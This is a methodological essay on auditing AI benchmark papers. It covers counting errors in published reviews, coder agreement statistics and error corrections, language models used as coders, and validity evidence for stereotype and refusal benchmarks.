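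Comparing scores with results from a more realistic setting would be much better evidence of that. For example, researchers could check whether the models that do well on medical exam questions are also the most useful to doctors. According to the results section, 31.2% of the papers include such a comparison. In the codebook counts, however, reviewers answered "yes" for only 23 papers, or about 5%, and chose "the benchmark is itself realistic" for another 119. The 31.2% appears to combine the two groups, although a realistic task is a good reason to trust a benchmark rather than a comparison with other results.

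### Two mismatches in the counts

Bean and colleagues posted the paper, labeled as the NeurIPS conference version, on 3 November 2025. Its main text and appendix don't match in two places, which could mislead anyone who cites the figures on definitions.

According to the main text, 52.2% of the definitions are widely agreed and 47.8% are contested. The appendix reverses the majority, with 203 answers of "widely agreed" (47.4%) and 225 of "contested" (52.6%). Someone may have swapped the labels, or the two sets of figures may describe different groups of papers. The main text refers only to the 348 papers that give a definition, while the appendix has 428 answers. The reviewers had to say whether the capability has an agreed definition, and they could do that for "reasoning" even if the paper never defined it.

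Both sets of figures could be right if most of the undefined capabilities are contested. For instance, 182 agreed and 166 contested definitions among the 348 papers would nearly match the percentages in the text, leaving 21 agreed and 59 contested answers for papers without a definition. It isn't possible to tell from the published totals which explanation is correct, but Bean and colleagues released their data, so anyone who needs the exact figure can recount. For most purposes it is enough to say that about half of the definitions are contested.

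The other mismatch is in the number of missing definitions. When asked whether the paper explicitly defines the capability, reviewers answered "no" in 99 of 447 answers (22%). On the codebook question about agreed and contested definitions, they chose "not defined" in 27 of 455 answers (6%). The 22% is the better figure because it comes from the direct question. The 6% probably shows only how often reviewers chose that option instead of judging the capability for themselves. Both totals are slightly higher than the 445 papers in the review, so some papers may appear twice.

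The figure has changed again in summaries of the review. On their research group's website, Bean and colleagues write that roughly half of the benchmarks test abstract phenomena without "clear, uncontested definitions". This combines missing and contested definitions, which together would make up 0.218 + 0.782 × 0.478, or 59%. Transformer's *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, an article about the review, states that about half of the papers gave no clear definition of what they meant to measure. Someone who read only the article would think that about 50% of the papers define the capability they test, but the reviewers found a definition in 78%.

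### Twelve papers scored on description

Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined description alone. They applied their scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 to five fields:

- the exact version of the benchmark, its items and its scoring program
- the harness, meaning the software, tools and stopping rules around the model
- the settings for generating answers
- the cost
- the reasons why systems failed, with counts

None of these fields covers why the authors made a choice, so a paper could get the highest score in all of them whether *J* is 0% or 100%.

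Eight of the papers introduced agent benchmarks, in which a model carries out tasks in several steps, usually with tools. Their average score was 0.38. The other four papers introduced older static benchmarks of fixed questions or programming problems. Their average was 0.66. These are averages of partial marks, so 0.38 doesn't mean the papers described 38% of their choices.

The harness field, which does not apply to static benchmarks, does not lower the agent papers' average, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it partly explains why those papers score lower. In their table, removing the field reduces the agent average to 0.36, because the papers scored slightly higher on the harness than on the other fields taken together. The largest differences are in cost, where the agent papers average 0 and the static ones 0.50, and in benchmark version, where the averages are 0.56 and 1.00.

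The cost scores are slightly inconsistent. The paper on MBPP, a set of programming problems, got a 1 for reporting the computing power and carbon emissions of training. The SWE-bench paper also reported the computing power for training a model, but got a 0 because it did not give the cost of running the test. If MBPP had received a 0 for the same reason, the static average would be 0.59. AgentBench also has two different scores for its version, 1 in the table and 0.5 in the summary of that field. Using 0.5 would lower the agent average from 0.38 to 0.36. The static papers stay well ahead after either correction, but four papers are too few to show much about static benchmarks in general.

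Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit sets a stricter standard for some details than the three grids do. A full mark for the harness requires a digest, a code that identifies one exact copy of the software environment, because a name or version label can later point to a different copy. None of the eight agent papers gave one. A standard this strict would also lower *D* in the grids, and the reporting gap would shrink even though the papers justified no more of their choices.

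### One metric name, several calculations

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) shows why a metric's name is often not enough to describe it. A coder who sees "we report accuracy" may wrongly assume that the authors have described their metric. The catalog covers 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and records each metric's name and how it is calculated.

"Accuracy" always means the number of correct results divided by the total, but what counts as a result varies. In one benchmark the result is a label for a harmful prompt, in another a short factual answer, and in a third a response that follows a set of rules. The meaning of "safety score" varies even more. NESSiE uses the term for whether a model withholds forbidden information, CASTLE for an equally weighted score of safety for particular users, and MedSafetyBench for a weighted score of medical safety.

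Metrics with similar names can reward opposite behavior. Some benchmarks count how often a model refuses harmful requests, and others count how often it refuses harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would get 100% on both, which is the best possible result on the first measure and the worst on the second. NESSiE avoids this problem with a combined score that requires a model to both withhold forbidden information and give out permitted information.

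If a metric has several versions, a paper that gives only its name should get a "no" for description, since another team could not calculate the score. An appeal to convention is also weaker than it looks if the "standard" metric has several versions, because the reader can't tell which one the authors used.

Solanke does not count how many benchmarks share a metric name but calculate the metric differently, and acknowledges that a full count would strengthen the argument. The catalog therefore shows that the problem exists in several kinds of metric, but not how common it is.

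### Earlier surveys and what they found about reasons

Three surveys from 2022 to 2024 are relevant to this debate. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 conference papers from 2017 to 2021, half on language processing and half on computer vision. Most of these papers presented or tested models instead of introducing benchmarks. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same statistical distribution as the training data. Only 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 reported error bars or a similar measure.

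Hutchinson and colleagues recorded which metrics the papers used, but not whether the papers explained those choices, so *J* can't be calculated from their results. They also worked out what a reader would have to assume to judge a product by benchmark results. One assumption is that all errors are equally bad. Accuracy penalizes a driving system equally for overlooking a pedestrian on the sidewalk and overlooking one crossing the road. Another is that accuracy on the test data will match accuracy in actual use. A paper can fully describe its metric and data without mentioning either assumption, and the reader would still not know why a high score should matter.

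Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, looked at 90 tests of social bias in language models, taken from 77 papers. In 11% of the tests it was unclear what kind of bias the authors wanted to study, and in 22% it was unclear how a good model should behave.

In one of the tests, a model has to fill in the country in a sentence about where pirates come from. The test counts a model as biased if it prefers some countries, such as Somalia, to others, such as Austria. But a model that rated all countries as equally likely would have to ignore that Austria has no coast. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues don't say whether a model should ignore such facts, but they object that many authors build an answer into their tests without discussing it. HELM's equal shares for White, Hispanic and Asian names raise the same problem.

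Of the 90 tests in the survey, 61 examined only a general-purpose model and not a product built on it. Some authors justified this by assuming that bias in the model carries over to the product, though the survey does not report how many. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no study that had shown a clear relationship between bias in the two for models that generate text, so in the grid this choice would be justified but not supported. Su Lin Blodgett is an author of both this survey and the ECBD framework, so their similar conclusions are not entirely independent.

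*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) is the survey closest to an audit of the reasons papers give for their design choices. It scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria developed from the literature and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. At least two of its authors reviewed each benchmark and agreed on a score of 0, 5, 10 or 15 for each criterion. The average was 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and 6.2 for implementation, which covers things such as working code. For example, 17 of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for repeating the published results.

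Two of the 14 design criteria are close to the "justify" questions in the ECBD worksheet: whether the developers describe how the capability translates into the task, and whether they made an informed choice of metric. The design average mixes these with criteria such as whether the paper reports human performance. A benchmark that scored 0 on both and 15 on the other 12 would still average 12 × 15/14, or 12.9, well above the mean. The scores for individual criteria, which Reuel and colleagues publish on their website, are therefore more useful to someone interested in reasons. Even these do not show whether the reasons are true, since the team considered judging construct validity a task for experts in each field.

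### Why nobody should pool the percentages

The surveys count different things at different levels. Only one row in the next table has a published percentage for anything close to justification, and that percentage is of whole papers.

| Survey | What it counts | Level | Result closest to justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson and colleagues | 195 papers that evaluate models | Description, with some evidence about chance | None; the survey identifies unstated assumptions |
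| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | 90 bias tests in 77 papers | Mainly description of the capability and the desired result | Some authors rely on an unproven assumption; no percentage |
| Reuel and colleagues | 24 benchmarks, including websites and code | Mainly description, with some criteria on reasons | Scores for single criteria, which the design average hides |
| Bean and colleagues | 445 papers that introduce benchmarks | Description of the capability; reasons and evidence combined | 53.4% address validity |
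| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 12 benchmark papers and their repositories | Description | None |
| Solanke | 195 safety benchmarks | Description of metrics | None |

Even when several surveys ask about the same practice, their results are hard to combine. Three of them looked at statistical uncertainty. In the 2022 survey, 16% of the papers reported significance and 13% reported error bars. The overlap is unknown, so between 16% and 29% did at least one. In the 2024 survey, ten of the 24 benchmarks (42%) came with repeated runs or some measure of uncertainty. In the 2025 review, the share was 16%. Reading these figures as a trend would mean that practice improved greatly by 2024 and then fell sharply within a year.

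Differences between the surveys explain this better than any change in practice. Reuel and colleagues prioritized widely used benchmarks, whose developers may have taken more care. They also accepted repeated runs as enough, and they searched official websites and code as well as papers. Bean and colleagues reviewed ordinary conference papers. The order of publication is also misleading, because the 2022 and 2025 surveys cover papers from overlapping years.

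The mix of fields can greatly affect a survey's overall result. Of the papers Hutchinson and colleagues took from a language-processing conference, 25% reported significance, compared with 28% from a medical imaging conference and none from a general computer vision conference. The overall figure of 16% therefore depends on how many papers they took from each. Without the general computer vision papers, it would have been 31 of 122, or 25%.

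Combining the three surveys would produce a figure that looks more reliable but describes no actual group of papers. Together they contain 664 papers and benchmarks, of which 17% would count as reporting uncertainty if only significance counts for the 2022 survey. That is almost the same as the result for Bean and colleagues alone, because their review supplies two-thirds of the total.

Another audit, *Frontier Lag* (2026), covers papers that test AI models in applied fields and treats benchmark design as an earlier stage in the process. Such a paper can justify using a benchmark for its own purpose even if the benchmark's creators gave no reasons for their design choices, or fail to justify that use even if they did.

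Measuring a trend requires asking the same question about papers from different years. Bean and colleagues come closest, since they plot how many papers discuss validity for each year their review covers. To measure the reporting gap, an auditor could fill in the grid for 100 papers drawn at random from their 445. The review already records whether each paper discusses validity, so the auditor could also find out how many design choices are typically justified in the papers that do.

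## Checking whether coders agree, including language models

For most of the papers in their review, Bean and colleagues relied on one expert to decide whether the authors defined the capability they were testing and addressed validity. Another expert might have answered differently, which would have changed the published percentages. Double coding shows how likely such disagreement is. Two coders apply the same rules to the same papers without seeing each other's answers, and the auditor compares the results.

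### Percent agreement and kappa

Suppose two coders read 50 papers and judge whether each one justifies its metric. Both answer "yes" for 12 papers and "no" for 26, and they disagree about the other 12. Their percent agreement is (12 + 26)/50, or 76%.

That figure includes luck, since two people who guess at random agree on half of all yes/no questions. The Brennan–Prediger kappa corrects for this:

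κ = (*P*ₒ − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*)

*P*ₒ is the share of papers on which the coders agree, and *k* is the number of possible answers. In the example, κ = (0.76 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.52. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than random guessing would produce.

The result depends on *k*, the number of codes. If the coders had chosen among the grid's six codes for justification and still agreed on 76% of the papers, kappa would be (0.76 − 0.167)/(1 − 0.167) = 0.71. Chance agreement is less likely with six codes, so the higher value is reasonable if coders use all six. But an unused code raises *k*, and therefore kappa, just as much. An auditor who publishes the share of justified choices should also calculate kappa for the yes-or-no question of whether a passage is R.

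Many studies instead use Cohen's kappa, which replaces 1/*k* with the agreement we would expect by chance, given how often each coder gave each answer. If each coder in the example said "yes" to 18 papers, or 36%, the expected agreement is 0.36² + 0.64² = 0.54, and Cohen's kappa is 0.48.

Brennan–Prediger kappa and Cohen's kappa can differ greatly when one answer is rare. Suppose two coders each find evidence for a design choice in three of 50 papers, and they agree on one of these. They also agree that 45 papers have no evidence, so their percent agreement is 92%. The Brennan–Prediger kappa is 0.84 and Cohen's kappa is 0.29. Bean and colleagues prefer the Brennan–Prediger version because they consider it more robust when answers are this uneven. Cohen's kappa is more informative here, though, because the coders disagree about four of the five papers in which either found evidence. Benchmark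 papers rarely support their choices, so the "supported" column of an audit will often be this uneven. The auditor should publish both statistics and the number of papers that both coders marked as supported.

### What the experts agreed on

Reviewers in the study by Bean and colleagues agreed 68.1% of the time on average across all 30 questions, with a mean Brennan–Prediger kappa of 0.524. Agreement varied widely between questions. The last column of the next table gives the agreement we would expect from two reviewers who answered at random but gave each answer as often as reviewers did in the whole review.

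| Question | Agreement | Kappa | Expected from the mix of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the metric require access to the model, and not just its responses? | 95.1% | 0.902 | 86.9% |
| Do the claims match the scope of the definition? | 92.7% | 0.854 | 92.4% |
| Does the paper report human performance? | 80.5% | 0.610 | 56.2% |
| Does the paper compare its results with other benchmarks? | 61.0% | 0.220 | 54.4% |
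| Do the authors address the validity of their benchmark? | 53.7% | 0.305 | 50.2% at most |
| Does the paper explicitly define the capability? | 53.7% | 0.073 | 65.5% |
| Would people really use a model for this task? | 31.7% | 0.146 | No counts available |

Reviewers agreed well on plain facts, such as whether a metric requires access to the model or whether the paper reports human performance. They agreed much less on the two questions closest to an audit of reasons, one about validity and one about definitions. Raw agreement was the same on both, but the kappas differ because the validity question apparently had three possible answers and the definition question had two.

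The high kappa for whether claims match the definition is misleading. Reviewers answered "yes" in 435 of 453 cases, so they would have agreed about as often by answering "yes" for 96% of papers without reading them.

The question about definitions has the opposite problem. Bean and colleagues state that two reviewers coded 46 papers, but the percentages imply that most questions had answers for only 41. For example, 53.66% is 22 out of 41, and no other denominator up to 46 gives that figure. This is an inference, but it fits the rest of their table. The reviewers agreed on whether to include 43 of the 46 papers, and if they agreed to exclude two of those, 41 remain.

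The reviewers therefore disagreed about 19 of 41 papers. Across the whole review, 78% of papers got a "yes" for defining their capability. At that rate, the 82 answers for these 41 papers would include about 18 "no" answers. Each disagreement includes one "no", so the 19 disagreements would account for all of them. Unless these papers were unusual, the reviewers agreed on few if any papers that lack a definition. With so few papers, the 95% margin of error on the 53.7% agreement rate is about 15 percentage points, but even at the top of that range kappa would be only 0.38.

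One lenient rule raises the average kappa. For questions that allowed more than one answer, Bean and colleagues counted two responses as agreeing if they overlapped by more than 30%. If one reviewer ticked only "multiple choice" and the other ticked that and two more formats, they shared one option in three, which counted as agreement.

### Other audits with human coders

Coders have disagreed for years about whether authors explain their choices. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS*, examined 121 papers on prediction methods from a leading machine learning conference. Two of the three reviewers read each paper, and the third read it if they disagreed. The kappas for the three pairs of reviewers were 0.71, 0.61 and 0.72 on whether a paper reports confidence intervals, but 0.13, 0.29 and 0.70 on whether authors who omit a comparison with the best existing method explain why.

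Some of that disagreement came from the previous question, since a reviewer who thought the paper included such a comparison had no reason to look for an explanation of its absence. Király and colleagues also noticed that some reviewers gave credit for comparisons they believed the field accepted, even if the paper had not identified them as the best available. Coders make the same mistake when they credit a paper with a reason it only implies. The 0.70 came from the two junior reviewers, while the senior reviewer agreed poorly with both, so an auditor who had used only the junior pair would have thought the question was clear.

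Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, report a similar contrast for papers that explain AI models' behavior by their internal parts. Two people coded 30 papers. They agreed on 80% of the papers when classifying the causal claim in the abstract (Cohen's kappa 0.56), but on only 57% when deciding whether the authors disclosed the assumptions behind it (kappa 0.26). The coders disagreed about informal remarks on limitations, which one might count as partial disclosure and the other might not.

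Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case, because clear papers would have been easier to code. That is possible, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year. They might have agreed more often if they had read the full papers, or if the rules had included an example of an informal remark. An auditor can't tell from low agreement alone whether the papers or the rules caused it.

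### How coding errors change a percentage

Coding errors do not necessarily cancel out in a large sample. If coders credit papers that give no reason more often than they overlook reasons, the published share of papers that justify their choices will be too high, however many papers they read.

Two rates describe a coder's errors. Sensitivity is the share of "yes" papers that the coder marks "yes", and specificity is the share of "no" papers that the coder marks "no". The correct answer here is the one the written rules require, which a group of careful coders could settle by discussion. If the true share is θ, the observed share *p* consists of correct and mistaken "yes" answers:

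*p* = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to AI systems that grade answers, using a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 as an example. If the reviewers who found that 53.4% of papers address validity had the same sensitivity and specificity, the true share would be (0.534 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.39. In 1,000 such papers, 390 would address validity, and the reviewers would recognize 351 of them. They would also wrongly credit 183 of the other 610, for a total of 534.

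If sensitivity were 0.7 and specificity 0.9, the same 53.4% would imply a true share of (0.534 + 0.9 − 1)/0.6 = 0.72. Reviewers would then be overlooking discussions of validity more often than crediting papers that have none.

Nobody has measured the reviewers' error rates, so neither 39% nor 72% is a better estimate than the published figure. But the assumed error rates are not extreme. Two coders who made errors independently at these rates would agree on about 67% of papers in the high-sensitivity case and 65% in the high-specificity case. The actual reviewers agreed on 54%, though the difference could be due to chance or to the reviewers having a third possible answer.

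These errors can change the reporting gap substantially because coders find reasons harder to judge than descriptions. Suppose an audit finds that papers describe 90% of their choices and justify 40%, a gap of 50 points. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95 for descriptions, the corrected share described is 94%. If coders overlook many reasons (sensitivity 0.7, specificity 0.9), the corrected share justified is 50% and the gap is 44 points. If they instead see reasons that aren't there (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7), the corrected share justified is 17% and the gap is 78 points.

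To use the correction, an auditor needs a set of papers with trusted answers, and a small set adds a lot of uncertainty. In the case where the corrected share is 39%, suppose the auditor estimated the error rates from 50 papers that address validity and 50 that don't. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the margin of error is about 16 points, compared with 5 for the uncorrected figure from 445 papers. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so the auditor should check more papers that don't address validity. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, such as ten papers of each kind, to find out where extra checking will help most.

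The correction helps little when coders are inaccurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the denominator would be 0.2, and a 2-point change in the observed share would move the corrected share by 10 points.

The error rates must also hold for the papers being corrected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction for a language model that judged whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. The model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on a test set that contained no pairs in which people had written both comments. The paper called applying these rates to such pairs "a plausible but untested assumption". An auditor who measures error rates on well-organized papers and applies them to confusing ones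 makes the same kind of assumption.

### Language models as coders

A language model can code hundreds of papers in the time a person needs for a few. In Anand's audit of papers that use an AI judge, a model coded 312 papers and had to quote its evidence. Manual spot checks matched its coding about 88% of the time.

Anand then asked a person to code 30 papers without seeing the model's answers or quotations. Agreement was again 88.0%, with a kappa of 0.73. It was perfect on whether the paper names the scoring model and nearly perfect on whether the authors repeated the evaluation (0.89). It was lower on whether they report uncertainty (0.65). It was lower still on whether they identify the exact version of the scoring model (0.45), because the person accepted less precise version names.

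A second model, from another company, answered the same questions and agreed only moderately with the first on repetition (0.47). One found it in 15% of papers and the other in 29%. Anand trusted the lower figure because the human coder agreed with the model that produced it. Without that check, he would have had no good way to choose. Coders can agree almost perfectly on a question that does not quite measure what the auditor wants to know. This one also counts authors who repeated the evaluation only to swap the order of the answers.

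In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) used the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to find how many of 522 prominent benchmarks test the difficulties of working in an organization, such as needing a manager's approval. For each of six kinds of difficulty, the model tagged whether the benchmark's paper mentions it, claims that the benchmark includes it, and measures it separately. Each "yes" required a quotation of up to 40 words, and a program deleted the tag if it couldn't find the quotation in the paper.

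To check the tags, Barres and colleagues reran the same model with the same settings on 40 benchmarks. The two runs agreed on 94% of the tags for claims. That shows the model is fairly consistent, but a model that misunderstands a definition can make the same mistake twice. Agreement by chance is also high because most tags are negative. The model found 235 claims in 3,132 possible cases, so two runs that assigned claims at random at that rate would agree 86% of the time. Barres and colleagues report no comparison with human coders.

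Neither study shows that a language model can recognize a reason for a design choice. Anand's questions are about stated facts, such as whether the authors name the judge. In the other study, the claim that a benchmark includes approval by a manager describes the benchmark's content, and a separate score for handling approvals may be useful evidence, but the model never had to decide whether the authors explain why such tasks measure the ability to work in an organization.

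*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) comes closer because the coders had to judge evidence. The study covers 40 technical reports on language models and examines whether the developers tested the features they present as new. A proper test compares the model with and without the feature, with everything else the same. Two models from different companies coded every report, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa was 0.67 for the quality of the test, compared with 0.73 to 0.88 for simpler facts, such as whether the report states the amount of computing power.

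The kappa of 0.67 covers the 51 novelty claims that both models found, but not the 53 that only one model found. After the third model's decisions, 73 claims remained, and 19 of them (26%) had a proper test. The third model had settled 33 of the 73, including seven of the 19. An audit of justification could have the same problem if each coder lists the design choices separately, so both should start from the same list.

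Türkoğlu points out that finding a quotation in a report does not prove that the coder read it correctly. The check also cannot find a reason that the coder overlooked. Because all the coders were language models, they may also make the same errors. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) makes the general point that agreement between two model readings "is not human intercoder reliability".

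Some evidence suggests that language models can handle questions of interpretation. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people and a model sorted software engineering papers into three types of "research posture". Cohen's kappa was 0.680 between the two people and 0.588 to 0.679 between the model and the people. However, they used only titles and abstracts, and a benchmark paper may give its reason for choosing a metric in an appendix.

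An auditor could directly test how well a model identifies reasons for design choices. Two people would code the same choices separately, then discuss their disagreements and settle on an answer key. The auditor would compare the model's codes with that key. Estimating a sensitivity of about 0.8 to within 10 percentage points requires roughly 60 choices with a genuine reason. If authors justify 40% of their choices, that means coding about 150. These should come from many papers, because a model that misreads one paper's writing style may get every choice in it wrong.

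*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) has a sensible rule for when a model is good enough to use, which the researchers set before looking at any scores. They would use a model for a question only if its agreement with the human answer key was within 0.05 of the agreement between the two human coders. A mid-priced model passed on ten of twelve questions, and a stronger one passed on the other two. The rule also needs a minimum level of human agreement. Without one, a model with a kappa of 0.03 would pass on the question about definitions in the review by Bean and colleagues, where human kappa was 0.073.

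### How to reduce and report disagreement

Narrower questions help most when coders disagree about what counts. Instead of asking whether a paper "explicitly defines" its capability, the auditor could ask whether a sentence says what the capability is, and separately whether the paper says what it excludes. A question about justification could become three:

1. Does the paper give any reason for the choice?
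2. Does the reason mention the capability or how systems will behave?
3. Does the paper state the connection, or must the reader supply it?

The auditor can work out the code from the coders' answers, but the questions can be too narrow. Coders would agree perfectly on whether a paragraph contains the word "because", but that is weak evidence of whether the paragraph justifies anything.

Quotations show why coders disagree, whether they are people or language models. If one coder quotes a passage and the other reports finding nothing, the second may have missed it, and a more careful search would fix that. If both quote the same sentence but assign different codes, the rule is unclear and needs another example.

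A second coder should work independently on a random sample of the papers, or on all of them if the audit is small. After both coders have recorded their codes, they can review each other's answers to find missed passages, as Liu and colleagues did with their worksheets. For questions about reasons, the second coder should preferably come from outside the team that wrote the rules, since team members may share an understanding that isn't written in them.

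The auditor should publish the original codes as well as the final ones. Király and colleagues could not agree on two papers even with a third reviewer, so they excluded both papers from the totals and printed the three reviewers' conflicting answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model extracted claims in two separate passes. Its author reread the source for every disagreement, then released both sets of answers and a record of each decision. But he had not kept the prompts or the names of the models, so nobody can repeat the extraction exactly.

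Published disagreements also give a range for the result, as ambiguous passages do. If both coders find a reason tied to the capability for 30 of 100 design choices, and only one finds such a reason for another 20, the share of justified choices is between 30% and 50%. The auditor can print that range next to the figure from the final codes.

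## What a missing reason shows about a benchmark

An audit can show that a paper gives no reason for a design choice, but not that the choice was bad. A coder can find this reporting gap by reading the paper. Finding a validity failure, where scores don't properly reflect the capability being tested, takes evidence about the test items or about how systems respond to them.

A lack of reported evidence for validity is easy to confuse with a lack of validity. *The Benchmark Trap* cites the review by Bean and colleagues, in which almost half of the papers did not address validity, and concludes that the "systematic lack of (evidence for) construct validity" makes many benchmarks "largely useless". With the words in parentheses, the phrase describes what authors report, but the benchmarks would be useless only if they lacked validity itself.

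### Four combinations

Authors can give reasons for a benchmark that works or for one that doesn't, and they can leave reasons out in both cases.

OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmless requests. Developers built benchmarks of this kind because a test with only harmful requests cannot detect a model that is too cautious. This reason is tied to the capability being tested, and OR-Bench passed a check in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026). CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyping, also came with reasons and evidence, but outside researchers found serious flaws in it.

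ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, was used for years to measure progress in image recognition before much of the argument for using it that way was made. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) put that argument together in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* and found that it holds for rankings of models, but not for their exact error rates. HELM gives no specific reason for using BoolQ to measure social bias, and there are no words to count when models answer "yes" or "no" as they should.

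| | Measurement holds up | Measurement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given | OR-Bench, in one statistical check | CrowS-Pairs |
| Reason missing or late | ImageNet, for ranking models | BoolQ as a test of social bias |

A missing reason can still be weak evidence of a problem. Suppose that 60% of benchmarks measure their capability well, and that authors justify their main choices for 60% of the good benchmarks and 40% of the bad ones. Out of 100 benchmarks, 24 good ones and 24 bad ones would lack justification, so missing reasons would lower the chance that a benchmark is good from 60% to 50%. These rates are invented. An auditor could estimate the real ones by counting good and bad benchmarks, with and without reasons, among those that other researchers have already tested.

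### Reading the items in stereotype benchmarks

Each item in CrowS-Pairs is a pair of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and the score depends on which sentence a language model assigns a higher likelihood. StereoSet, which appeared at about the same time, has a similar design. One of its items is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft", "determined" and "fish".

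*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports that crowd workers approved 80% of sampled CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of sampled StereoSet items, and concludes that CrowS-Pairs is "substantially more reliable". In the grid, this comparison would count as evidence for the choice of items.

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined both datasets, along with two that test how systems interpret pronouns. They asked what each benchmark was supposed to measure and whether its items measured it. The benchmarks often didn't make clear what they were measuring, and only about 3% of the pairs in CrowS-Pairs were free of the problems the team looked for. One of the items they criticized was the true statement that Afghanistan borders Pakistan.

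The crowd workers' approval couldn't rule out such problems. CrowS-Pairs had a higher approval rate than StereoSet, which shows that it is the better of the two, but both could be poor. Approval of a sentence pair also doesn't show that a model reveals a stereotype when it rates one sentence as more likely than the other. The model might rate a sentence as more likely because it is true or because its words are more common.

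Later researchers accepted the criticism. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) describes both datasets as containing considerable noise and cleans them using the guidelines Blodgett and colleagues proposed.

### Comparing how benchmarks rank models

Desai and colleagues checked benchmarks by examining their results instead of their items. Hanna Wallach is an author of both this study and the one on stereotypes, so the two teams overlap, but their methods are very different.

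Their approach comes from the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who published it in 1959. Two tests of the same trait should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different traits should agree less (discriminant validity). For example, two reading tests should rank a class of students in a similar order, and neither should agree as closely with a running test.

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of them for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety concepts such as bias. They used at most 1,000 items per benchmark and gave no worked examples in the prompts. To find benchmarks that should agree, they took the stated purpose of each from its paper and grouped similar purposes under one label. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the model rankings on every pair of benchmarks:

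ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If one benchmark ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D, the ranks of four models differ by one, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 4/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

Desai and colleagues excluded eight benchmarks before the main analysis, leaving 48. Four of the eight, including BoolQ, were saturated, meaning that the gap between the best model and the median model was less than 5% of the possible score range. On the other four, the rankings depended on whether models used the expected answer format. Desai and colleagues found these by comparing their results with HELM's. This was a rough check because only three models appeared in both studies, and with three models and no ties, swapping two adjacent models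 in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

Rankings from capability benchmarks under the same label agreed fairly well, with an average correlation 0.29 higher than for the safety labels. Benchmarks for bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content often agreed little with others under the same label, and some pairs were negatively correlated.

However, apart from summarization, the model rankings from two benchmarks with different capability labels agreed as closely, on average, as those from two with the same label. A reasoning benchmark therefore ranked models much as a knowledge benchmark did.

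In a second analysis, Desai and colleagues used individual answers from 37 benchmarks. They assumed that model *m* answers item *i* correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θₘ − *b*ᵢ)), where θₘ is the model's ability and *b*ᵢ is the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, then predicted answers they had held back. If two benchmarks measure different things, the fit with separate abilities should predict those answers better.

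The measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The largest gain for any two labels was 0.062, for refusal paired with over-refusal.

Desai and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal and over-refusal are distinct concepts. But model rankings on the two had an average correlation of −0.42, and the single-ability formula cannot represent an inverse relationship. A single trait, caution, could raise a model's score on one and lower it on the other. The OR-Bench check doesn't settle the question either, because it compared over-refusal with reasoning, knowledge and comprehension but not with refusal.

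### When the score format matters more than the concept

Benchmarks may also agree because they use the same method. Desai and colleagues tested this with the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They distinguished three score formats: multiple choice, written answers scored by exact match, and written answers scored by another AI model. In a regression predicting how closely two benchmarks agree, sharing a format was a better predictor than sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Both effects were statistically significant.

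The contrast between format and concept grew when scoring methods were divided only into scoring by an AI model and everything else. The coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

This second result is less convincing than it looks. According to the study's list of scoring methods, AI models scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The exception was a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, whose rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests. The regression can therefore hardly separate the effect of being scored by an AI model from the effect of testing refusal. The three-way comparison is better evidence because the reasoning benchmarks include both multiple-choice and written answers.

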